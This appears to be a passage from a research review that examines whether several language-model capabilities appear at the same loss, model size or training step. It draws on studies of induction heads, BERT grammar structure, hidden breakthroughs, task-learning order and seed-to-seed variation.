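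CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, both took off at 1.83, within 0.02 of MMLU's onset. The three tests cover quite different subjects. In one respect they are better evidence for coinciding onsets than the threshold at 2.2, because none of them is a translation or counterpart of another.

But the way the tasks were chosen made them more likely to take off at similar losses. Snell and colleagues needed tasks on which the 3-billion-parameter model never took off and the two larger models did, so each task had to take off in the narrow band of loss between the end of the small run and the end of the large ones. CoLA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU also all ask the model to choose between given answers, so they may share a skill that GSM8K does not need. That explanation is uncertain, because RACE uses a similar multiple-choice format to MMLU and improved from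 the start.

The threshold also shifts with the training data. The two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training text. Losses on different training sets aren't comparable, so Snell and colleagues measured both versions on C4, a separate collection of web text. MMLU took off at a loss of 2.23 in the first version and 2.32 in the second. CommonsenseQA also took off earlier in the second. A given ability therefore doesn't appear at the same loss in every model. The 2.23 is close to the 2.2 that Du and colleagues found, but this is a coincidence, since they measured loss on different text with different tokens.

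Tasks could still take off together even if the model size at which they do so depends on the training data, since better data might lower that size by the same amount for every task. Testing this would require measuring the size at which many tasks take off, for each of several training sets, and the two OpenLLaMA versions provide this for only one task.

### How often scores follow loss at all

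For many tasks, it is hard to find the point where performance takes off. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores improved in step with a simple function of the loss. Scores did so on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, as loss fell, performance got worse, rose and then dropped, fluctuated too much to fit a curve, showed no trend, or improved suddenly after a flat stretch.

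The 61% covers all five irregular patterns, and breakthroughs are only one of them, so it is not the share of tasks that jump. A task with no trend may also not have started to improve yet. Lourie and colleagues found, for example, that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in one group of models because they covered too narrow a range of loss, but showed a trend in another group with a wider range.

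Small changes in the set-up could also alter the pattern. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved consistently in another, where the questions had more answer options. The loss at which a task takes off also depends on the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on two different collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do much better than the RedPajama models at a given loss. This isn't a problem within a single series of models, where loss is measured on the same text for every task, but it makes agreement between studies hard to interpret.

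More recent work partly restores the case for using loss to measure capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as the pre-training data stays the same, even if their size, architecture or tokens differ. Neither paper compares when different tasks take off.

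*Small-Scale Experiments* points to another way that comparing models by parameter count could mislead. Small models are very sensitive to training settings, such as the size of each update. When Lourie and colleagues tried settings at random, only 7.9% of them brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. They could not recover a reliable scaling law with 16 sets of settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. A badly tuned small model will probably do worse than it should on most tasks, so a well-tuned larger one could seem to improve suddenly on all of them at once. Their models are tiny by current standards and the sensitivity fades with size, so this is more of a concern for small experiments than for models like PaLM.

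### Forecasting onsets from weaker models

If researchers could predict onsets in advance, they would not have to wait for a large model to find out whether many tasks were about to take off together. Snell and colleagues found a way to do this over short distances. When they fine-tuned a model on examples of a task, which means training it further on them, the task took off at a higher loss, so weaker models could already do it. The more examples they used, the earlier the onset. They described the shift as

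$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where *D* is the number of examples and *k*, *α* and *C* are constants. They fitted the curve to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, then extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is a forecast of where a model will take off without any fine-tuning.

| Test | Forecast onset (loss) | Measured onset (loss) | How far ahead, in compute |
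|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3-fold |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9-fold |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3-fold |

All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the measured onset, which was the standard for success, but forecasting a joint jump would require a stricter standard. The method correctly put GSM8K first, but it reversed the order of the other three tasks and spread their forecast onsets over 0.086, when the measured onsets lay within 0.019. A researcher who had only the forecasts would have expected those three tasks to take off separately, although their measured onsets nearly coincided.

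This problem is worse for harder tasks. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. They expect models trained in the same way to take off on APPS at around 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Dozens of tasks could take off one after another within that range.

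## Changes during training that lift several abilities at once

Checkpoints saved during training are more closely spaced than finished models, and in a few training runs several measures of performance improve abruptly at about the same step. These runs are the best evidence that capabilities jump together. The strength of that evidence depends on how many separate abilities improved, by how much, and whether everything else continued at its usual pace.

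### Induction heads

An attention head is a component of a language model that brings information from other tokens in the text to the token being processed. Each layer has several heads, and training determines which tokens each one draws on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text.

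The mechanism has two steps. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached another "Mrs". In an earlier layer, one attention head has already added to each token information about the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". In a later layer, the induction head matches the current "Mrs" to that information and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including names that weren't in the training data. A standard model with only one layer can't do it, because the second step uses the result of the first.

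Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. In the models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For the large models, this was 1–2% of the way through training.

To measure how well the models used context, the researchers compared the average loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th, which should be easier to predict because more text comes before it. Before induction heads formed, the difference was less than 0.15, which means a model typically gave the correct token at most 16% more probability at position 500 than at position 50. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4, or about 49% more probability, and it stayed there for the rest of training. It was similar in models of different sizes.

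The average loss on all text also fell unusually fast in this period, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. Learning a skill like arithmetic would barely affect that curve, so Olsson and colleagues took the bump as a sign of a widespread change in the models' predictions.

There is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in small models. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could directly use information about the preceding token, even one-layer models showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier than before. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all the benefit of a longer context. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar result on an artificial task where the answer is a label that appears earlier in the text. As the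 induction heads formed, the loss suddenly dropped to almost zero and accuracy reached 99.99%.

The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not run the removal test on them and had only about 15 checkpoints per run, so changes that seem simultaneous may have happened at different points in training. They also suggest another possible cause of the changes. The model may be learning to combine heads from different layers at this point, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

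The gain affected a lot of text, but when Olsson and colleagues examined the opening paragraph of a *Harry Potter* novel, most of the predictions that changed involved repeated words. Some predictions got worse. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models became less able to predict the first mention of "Mrs Potter".

A few induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model had broader uses. One linked words with the same meaning in English, French and German. Another helped sort phrases into categories and directed about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the correct category. So the same mechanism may contribute to many abilities. But these examples are hand-picked and don't show that translation or classification improved when induction heads first formed.

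The timing of the jump also depends on how a model is trained. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length would therefore make the head take about four times as long to emerge. They could explain its emergence by movement along three dimensions of the model's parameters, which suggests that a single mechanism forms rather than many separate ones.

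### Do induction heads drive few-shot learning?

If few-shot prompting relied mainly on induction heads, their formation could improve performance on many tasks at once. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. If a prompt contains English words with their French translations, function-vector heads produce something like an instruction to translate into French. If researchers add that output while the model processes a prompt without examples, the model will often do the task anyway.

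Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing their output with its average value, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten solved examples in each prompt. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Because heads that score highly on one function often score fairly highly on the other, they repeated the test while leaving the top 2% of heads of the other type intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still reduced it greatly.

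This is consistent with the finding that induction heads help models use context, because the two studies measured different things. Yin and Steinhardt also measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, that difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the gap between the two kinds of head narrowed in larger models. Predicting later tokens in ordinary text and learning a task from examples are therefore partly separate abilities, and a jump in the first is not evidence of a jump in the second.

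Function-vector heads also emerge considerably later in training than induction heads. Many start as induction heads and later become function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction heads make it easier for a model to learn the more complex mechanism. If so, the early jump helps the model acquire few-shot learning, but the two abilities still emerge one after the other.

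Accuracy on many few-shot tasks might still jump together when function-vector heads form. Disabling heads in a trained model can't test this, because it shows which heads the model relies on after training, not when its accuracy on each task first rose.

### Grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a jump that affected a wider range of tests. They studied BERT, an older language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relationships. In the phrase "builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to the verb and another to the adjective.

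The researchers trained BERT with three seeds and measured how often the attention heads' strongest links matched the grammatical structure of sentences over the first 300,000 training steps. In every run, the match rose suddenly and then levelled off, and the model's performance on grammar tests improved sharply soon afterwards. Both changes happened during a steep drop in the loss that spanned 20,000 to 30,000 steps, so the gap between them was shorter than that.

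The grammar benchmark, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves" over "These patients do respect himself". Performance on most types of question in BLiMP improved clearly at the same point in training. The jump remained when Chen and colleagues used the models' relative probabilities instead of counting correct answers, so the scoring rule did not cause it.

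Most of the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, also improved abruptly, but earlier, when the internal structure formed. Scores on some BLiMP questions fell at that point, and the main gain on BLiMP followed soon after. Each of these two groups of gains covered most of the tasks in one benchmark.

To test whether the internal structure caused the later gains, the researchers trained some models with a penalty for attention between grammatically related words and others with a reward for it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

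| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the penalty stayed on throughout, neither the structure nor the grammar scores showed a clear jump. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. That seems too strong. Guessing would score 0.5 on BLiMP, and the suppressed models kept about 70% of the normal models' advantage over chance. The structure seems to explain the sudden gain in grammatical ability, but less than a third of the normal models' ability at this stage.

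More structure doesn't always improve performance either. Encouraging it during training left the BLiMP score unchanged and lowered the GLUE score by 0.15. Among 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with more of this structure were not better at grammar.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict a hidden word from passages of various lengths. In normal training, performance improved suddenly at every length at once. When they suppressed the structure, it improved on the longest passages first and then on progressively shorter ones. But the jump in normal training came later, when they were saving checkpoints less often, and they acknowledge that this may have made separate improvements look simultaneous.

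They also note that poor training settings may cause some abrupt transitions, which could disappear with a better architecture or optimiser. All the tests here concern English, so this is a joint jump within language ability. We can't infer from it whether mathematics, for example, would improve at the same moment.

### Several measures of one change

The shifts in word length and vocabulary reported in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* are a different case because a single change could produce all of them. Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They repeated the training with five seeds and had each model generate 30,000 characters at every checkpoint. They classified a generated word as correct if it appeared in the training text and incorrect otherwise.

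They place the transition at steps 230 to 250. Around then, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, while the variety of correct words began to grow faster. The overall loss did not change suddenly.

Hong and Hong also divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each window, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and fell, while the ratio for incorrect words started below 1 and rose towards it. They interpret these changes as a coordinated reorganisation, and treat their agreement with the other measures as strong evidence of a real transition.

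But the two ratios would swap in this way whenever a model starts to get more words right. Suppose each word is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window of 21 has a mean of 21*q* and a variance of 21*q*(1 − *q*), so

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}} = 1 - q$$

For incorrect words, the ratio is *q*. If *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9, even if *q* rises smoothly. Hong and Hong also measured how far the whole distribution of counts was from a Poisson distribution. This distance should change in a similar way, because a Poisson distribution fits these counts well only when the counted words are rare.

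So these statistics add little independent evidence to the changes in word length and vocabulary. The timing is also less exact than the claim of synchronised breaks suggests. The variety of correct words grew fastest between steps 250 and 400, and Hong and Hong describe step 300 as still approaching the transition. They acknowledge that they tested only one architecture and one dataset, and that practical language models usually process units larger than single characters.

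We can test whether two scores measure separate capabilities by checking whether one can change without the other. This happened with GLUE and BLiMP, where encouraging grammatical structure in BERT lowered its GLUE scores but not its BLiMP scores. There is no comparable evidence that the measures in the Shakespeare study capture separate capabilities.

### Breakthroughs under a smooth loss

The jumps described so far are unusual enough that researchers noticed them in the loss curve or with specially designed measures. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that models have many more sudden gains that the total loss hides, just as an average score can hide staggered jumps on separate tasks.

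They look for these gains by splitting the loss in two ways. They follow the loss on each token separately, and they also attribute changes in that loss to different directions of change in the model's parameters. A direction is a fixed combination of parameter changes, such as increasing some and decreasing others in set proportions. For a small update, the change in the loss *L* on an example *x* is roughly

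$$L(x; w_{t+1}) - L(x; w_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x; w_t)\rangle\,\langle b, w_{t+1}-w_t\rangle$$

where *w_t* is the full set of parameters at step *t* and *b* is a direction. The first term in angle brackets is how quickly the loss changes along that direction, and the second is how far training moved the parameters along it. If the loss falls by 2 per unit of movement and the parameters move 0.1 units, that direction accounts for a reduction of 0.2.

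The full method, POLCA, also corrects for the curvature of the loss. It takes the directions in which the total loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints and discards those that didn't reduce the loss over the whole run. For each remaining direction, it groups tokens whose losses changed in similar ways at similar times.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups reflected each digit's position in the answer but not whether the sum required carrying a one. In the group with the highest share of carrying, only 51% of tokens involved it, compared with 97% when they used POLCA. The model therefore seems to have learned carrying in a separate breakthrough that the ordinary loss curves did not show.

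They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. The groups often matched grammatical patterns, such as using "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Different groups changed suddenly at different points in training. Ordinary loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in the run.

These results suggest that different skills jump at different times. Each breakthrough improves predictions on many tokens at once, but those tokens all depend on one narrow skill. Kangaslahti and colleagues also note that if one concept depends on another, the model has to learn them in order, which is a reason to expect staggered jumps.

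The evidence has limits, though. In the addition experiment, 36% of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. But the formula counts the point where a curve bends most as its breakthrough, and even a gentle curve has such a point, so the 36% is not the share of groups that jumped. With randomly chosen directions, the figure was 3%, which suggests that the late bends reflect something real about training, but not that they were all sharp. Both models are also very small, and a single direction may combine several skills.

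A smooth loss curve is good evidence against a simultaneous jump in skills that affect much of the training text, since induction heads alone caused a bump. It is much weaker evidence against a simultaneous jump in rare skills. Suppose ten skills each matter for one token in 1,000, and learning each one reduces the loss on its tokens by 1. If all ten appeared at the same step, the average loss would fall by 0.01, which would be easy to miss. Advanced mathematics and hacking are probably this rare, so they could jump together even if the loss curve is smooth.

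## The order and the chance in when skills appear

A smooth loss curve can hide the moment when a rare skill appears, so researchers have to test each skill separately at a series of checkpoints. Comparing results across models shows whether skills appear in a consistent order, and comparing them across random seeds shows how much of the timing is due to chance. Wide gaps between skills that appear in a consistent order would be evidence against a joint jump, as would chance affecting each skill's timing independently.

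### A similar order in different models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracks how open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters perform on 91 small tasks during training. Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composites, which chain simple tasks together. In one, the model must turn "run" into "RUNNING", and in another it must translate "hola" into English and spell the answer backwards. Only an exact match counts as correct.

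The models come from four families with different training text. Liu and colleagues took about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each run, or from the full 300 billion for Pythia. They defined a task's onset as the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold (80% in the main analysis). Then they ranked the tasks by onset in each model and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of models. The correlation is 1 if two models learned the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

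The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. The text describes nine models, but the correlation table adds a tenth, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The lowest correlation was between the smallest and largest models, which also belong to different families. Copying appeared first, followed by simple changes to strings and finding facts in a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning appeared last.

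The models' shared order is evidence against a single jump in performance on all 91 tasks. If performance on every task had started to rise sharply at the same checkpoint, the tasks would all be tied and there would be no order.

How far apart the onsets were is harder to determine, because the rank correlation would be the same whether copying came 60 billion or 600 billion tokens before multi-step arithmetic. Liu and colleagues report checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Several groups of tasks had their onsets roughly in sequence, so the first and last groups were probably at least a few checkpoints apart.

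Several tasks within a group could still have jumped together. With 91 tasks and about 20 checkpoints, many tasks must share a checkpoint, and the results can't show which of those tasks came first. For instance, the whole period in which induction heads form could fall between two of these checkpoints.

### Tasks that the models never learn

Some of the agreement between models' rankings comes from tasks that were too hard for them. Liu and colleagues put every task that a model never learned into one group at the end of its ranking. The rankings of two models that fail the same tasks therefore match on those tasks, even if the models learned everything else in unrelated orders.

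Tasks that neither model learns can raise the rank correlation a lot. Suppose two models both fail to learn the same 12 of the 91 tasks and learn the other 79 in random orders. The rank correlation would still be about 0.34. With 30 unlearned tasks, it would be about 0.69. Twelve unlearned tasks may be realistic, because Liu and colleagues kept only 26 of the 38 composites in a later analysis. They dropped the tasks on which scores barely changed, which turned out to be composites that involve reversing a word. Models usually failed these throughout training.

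Models do learn the hard tasks later than the rest, so the agreement about those tasks is real. But it doesn't show that models learn the other tasks in a fixed order.

Liu and colleagues also tried a relative threshold, which defines a task's onset as the point where a model reaches a set fraction of its own best score on that task. The table gives the correlations for the nine models under four definitions of onset.

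| Definition of onset | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

They suggest that relative thresholds are misleading because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early, without being able to do the task. That seems right for tasks with very low scores. But a relative threshold also removes nearly all tasks from the unlearned group, since any model whose best score is above zero will reach half of it. Part of the drop from about 0.8 to 0.5 may come from losing the agreement on those tasks. A mean of 0.5 still suggests some shared order.

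The second row of the table matters because some of the tests are short enough to pass by guessing. The three logic tests have 12 questions each and seem to need only true-or-false answers. A model that guessed would get at least 10 of 12 right about 2% of the time, so over 20 checkpoints it would pass the 80% threshold at least once in about a third of runs. Requiring three checkpoints in a row above the threshold removes nearly all of these false onsets, and the correlations remain high.

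### Skills and their combinations

If a composite task depends on simpler skills, a model should learn those skills first. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 others, the model learned the composite before one of its components, and in three it learned the composite before both. Liu and colleagues don't explain how 38 composites produce 76 cases.

The 54 cases are weaker evidence of a learning sequence than they look. A composite counts as respecting the order even if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its components, or if the model never learns it. The 80% threshold can also make composites appear to be learned later than their components. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes both only 72% of the time. Both components have then passed the threshold but the composite hasn't, even if the model could combine them from the start.

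All three complete reversals involve giving a first letter. In the simple task, the model gives the first letter of a whole sentence, while in the composites it works with a single word, so the supposed component may be harder than the composite.

Liu and colleagues also found that related tasks tend to have similar learning curves. They represented each task by a model's average internal activity while answering it correctly. They then predicted how accuracy on each composite task would change during training, using only the curves of other tasks and giving more weight to those with similar representations. The average error was 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. It grew by 13.5 points when they used only simple tasks, so composites resemble one another more than they resemble their components.

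They also report that the predictions explain 68% to 84% of the variation in the composites' curves. I put less weight on this than on the small errors, because it comes from a correlation between levels, and almost any two curves that rise during training will correlate. The small errors are consistent with closely related tasks starting to improve rapidly at similar times, with different families of tasks doing so at different times.

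### Shared phases in word prediction

Models trained on different text might learn skills in a similar order because they all learn to predict the next word, and they learn the easiest ways of doing so first. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this on 1,418 checkpoints. Most are from transformers, the standard type of language model, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The rest are from two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV.

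For each checkpoint, the researchers measured how closely the probability a model gives to a word follows three simple cues: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words in a large body of text (its 5-gram probability), and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words.

All the models went through the same three phases. First, they came to rely heavily on how common a word is. Then they relied less on this cue and more on 5-gram probability. Finally, the balance between the cues stabilized. At the peak of the first phase, the three cues together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. After the earliest training steps, they always explained at least half.

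Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of two GPT-2 models went through them earlier than the larger one. The amount of text a model had processed didn't explain these differences in timing any better than the number of training steps did.

These phases concern word prediction, not success on tasks, so they are not joint jumps in the sense used here. They may still affect when models can start to succeed at tasks. Michaelov and colleagues note that the larger models began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks only in the last phase, and suggest that models have to get past the simple cues before this can happen. If so, many abilities would share an earliest point in training at which they could appear, but they could still appear at different times after it.

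### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Most of the comparisons of task order use one training run per model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how much results depend on the run by training small models on addition with 200 random seeds at each size. They trained the models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums.

At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded on the longer sums and a group that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, except for a sudden change from two layers to three. The score of the most typical run therefore jumped at a certain size, while the average over all runs rose much more smoothly. Someone who trained a single model at each size might see a sharp jump with one seed and steady improvement with another.

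When Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token instead of by exact match, the runs still fell into two groups, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the split.

The same thing happened with MMLU, the exam benchmark. Pre-training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers took finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, replaced parts of the upper layers with random values and trained them again on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to zero, and others scored 25% or more. The copies with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around chance or better. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU but not in the overall training loss, which varied smoothly from seed to seed.

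The copies that scored near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format. Every MMLU subject uses this format, so a run that learns it should improve in history, law and physics at once. That joint jump in scores would not show that the model knew more about any of these subjects. The experiment also tests relearning, since the original models could already do the task, and a model trained from scratch might behave differently.

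Another experiment shows that a larger model isn't always more predictable. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, on examples that fit two rules. The correct rule moves the sentence's main auxiliary verb to the front, and the incorrect one moves the first auxiliary. On sentences where the rules give different results, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

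Each experiment covers one task, so none shows whether a run that succeeds at addition would also succeed at something else, which is the crucial question for joint jumps. Suppose each of ten tasks has a 10% chance of success in a small model, 50% in a medium one and 90% in a large one, and a researcher trains one model of each size. Any given task then has a 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, chance of failing in the small model and succeeding in the medium one.

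If luck is independent for each task, four or five of the ten tasks will typically appear between these two sizes, and the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 3,000. If instead a lucky run succeeds at every task, the chance that all ten appear together is 45%. In both cases, the average over many seeds rises from 10% to 50% to 90% on every task. Averaging over seeds therefore gives a better estimate of how each task improves with size, but it could hide joint jumps in individual runs.

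### One skill in fifty runs

Zhao and colleagues looked mainly at finished models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when a skill appears during training. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size.

Their tasks are very simple. One is to finish copying a string that appeared earlier in the prompt, another is to continue a numbered list, and a third is to name the person John gave something to in a sentence that mentions John and Mary. Each test is a single prompt with one correct next token, and the skill's onset is the first checkpoint at which the model gives that token the highest probability. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the timing is much more precise than in Liu and colleagues' study.

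When models began to copy varied widely between models of the same size trained with different random seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy, while all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned earlier on average. In individual runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. Slow progress can be hard to see in a plot of probability, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would look flat on an ordinary graph, but the jump was not caused by scoring answers as pass or fail.

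To find out what had changed inside the models, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint without the skill and the first one with it. For each attention head, they recorded which preceding tokens it attended to in the later checkpoint, then made the same head in the earlier checkpoint attend to those tokens, changing nothing else. They then altered the 16 heads with the largest effect on the correct answer all at once, which recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance.

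So the earlier model could already do most of the processing and mainly lacked the right information to work on. However, the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt, and the experiment brought the skill forward by only one checkpoint. A model from much earlier in training might have lacked other things too.

An artificial task shows more clearly how a model's progress spreads out when it has to find several attention patterns separately. A small transformer received 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on three of the original digits. The model had to discover which three mattered for each output. The loss fell in separate drops as the model learned each output, and the order in which it learned them varied with the random seed.

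Baherwani and colleagues then repeated the training with a strong nudge towards the correct attention patterns for every output. The model learned the whole task almost immediately, and the overall loss curve looked like a single drop. This small experiment shows directly that removing one kind of obstacle can turn staggered jumps into a joint one. But the researchers supplied 16 separate solutions, and to get the same effect on its own, a model would have to find something that solved many tasks at once.

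### What shared attention patterns imply

If skills appear when a model learns the right attention patterns, we might expect two skills that use the same patterns to appear together. Baherwani and colleagues have some evidence on this from seven of the runs with 410 million parameters. They tested several copying prompts and found the 16 most important attention heads for each prompt. The overlap between these sets averaged 0.23 (where 1 would mean identical sets), compared with 0.05 for sets chosen at random.

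Yet the model learned to complete the different prompts at different steps, even though they were all examples of one task. This strongly suggests that sharing some attention heads is not enough to make skills jump together. The researchers speculate that one mechanism does the copying while others detect when to use it, and that the model learns these other mechanisms at different times. With an overlap of 0.23, most of the heads were not shared, so skills with more in common might still appear together.

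In another experiment, researchers trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial data before any ordinary text. The data was either sequences of nested brackets or patterns generated by simple rules. These models learned to repeat a word from earlier in the prompt sooner than models without this preparation, but they didn't consistently learn to continue numbered lists sooner. The result is tentative because the experiment used four random seeds, but it suggests that two basic skills can have separate causes even when both depend on earlier text.

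### How a stable order fits with random timing

A consistent order across models and random timing within them seem to conflict, but both can be true. Suppose the point at which skill *i* appears in run *s* is

$$t_{is} = m_i + g_s + e_{is}$$

where *m_i* is the average onset of the skill, *g_s* is how early or late the whole run is, and *e_is* is luck that affects only that skill in that run. If the averages are far apart compared with the luck, most runs will have a similar order even though every individual onset is uncertain.

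In this model, the correlation between the onsets in two runs is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Liu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.81, which would mean that luck has a standard deviation about half that of the skills' average times of appearance. If luck follows a normal distribution, two skills whose averages are one standard deviation apart would appear in the wrong order in only about 7% of runs. For two skills a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the figure would be nearly 40%.

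These numbers are rough because the models in Liu and colleagues' study differ in size and training text as well as in luck, and because unlearned tasks raise the correlation. But they show why copying can reliably come before multi-step arithmetic while the order of two similar tasks changes from run to run. The artificial task with 16 outputs is an extreme case because each output was about equally hard, so the averages did not differ and luck alone decided the order.

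Skills jump together only if their average onsets are close and the separate luck is small. The shared term *g_s* doesn't change the gaps between onsets. A consistent order suggests that the average onsets of many skills are not close. The variation between seeds suggests that the luck is not small, at least for simple skills in small models, so even skills with the same average onset would often appear separately.

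### Whether onsets move together across seeds

The variation between seeds could come from *g_s* or from *e_is*. If it comes mostly from *g_s*, a run that learns copying early will also learn everything else early. Testing this requires checking whether the onsets of different skills are correlated across many runs. Baherwani and colleagues had the data to do this for their tasks but do not report the correlation.

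*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the best resource for the test. It released 50 Pythia runs, ten seeds for each of the same five sizes, with 154 checkpoints per run. The seeds change both the starting parameters and the order of the training text, so "luck" here includes both. The paper's main analyses compare accuracy, internal representations and parameters across seeds, but don't test whether the onsets of different tasks are correlated.

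Accuracy on most benchmarks was similar across seeds throughout training. But when van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to individual questions on two science benchmarks, the seeds agreed only moderately, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Two runs with nearly the same score therefore got different questions right. This fits Baherwani and colleagues' finding that luck affects single prompts, and suggests that much of that luck averages out over a whole benchmark.

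The researchers also divided each run into stages, using statistics such as the size and spread of the parameters. In the models with 160 million parameters, the second stage began at about step 2,000 in every run, and the third at about step 18,000, with a standard deviation of only 800 steps. If whole runs were often early or late, we would expect more variation. But every run also followed the same schedule for the size of its updates, which may have aligned these stages across runs without affecting when each skill appeared. In the largest models, the stages varied much more.

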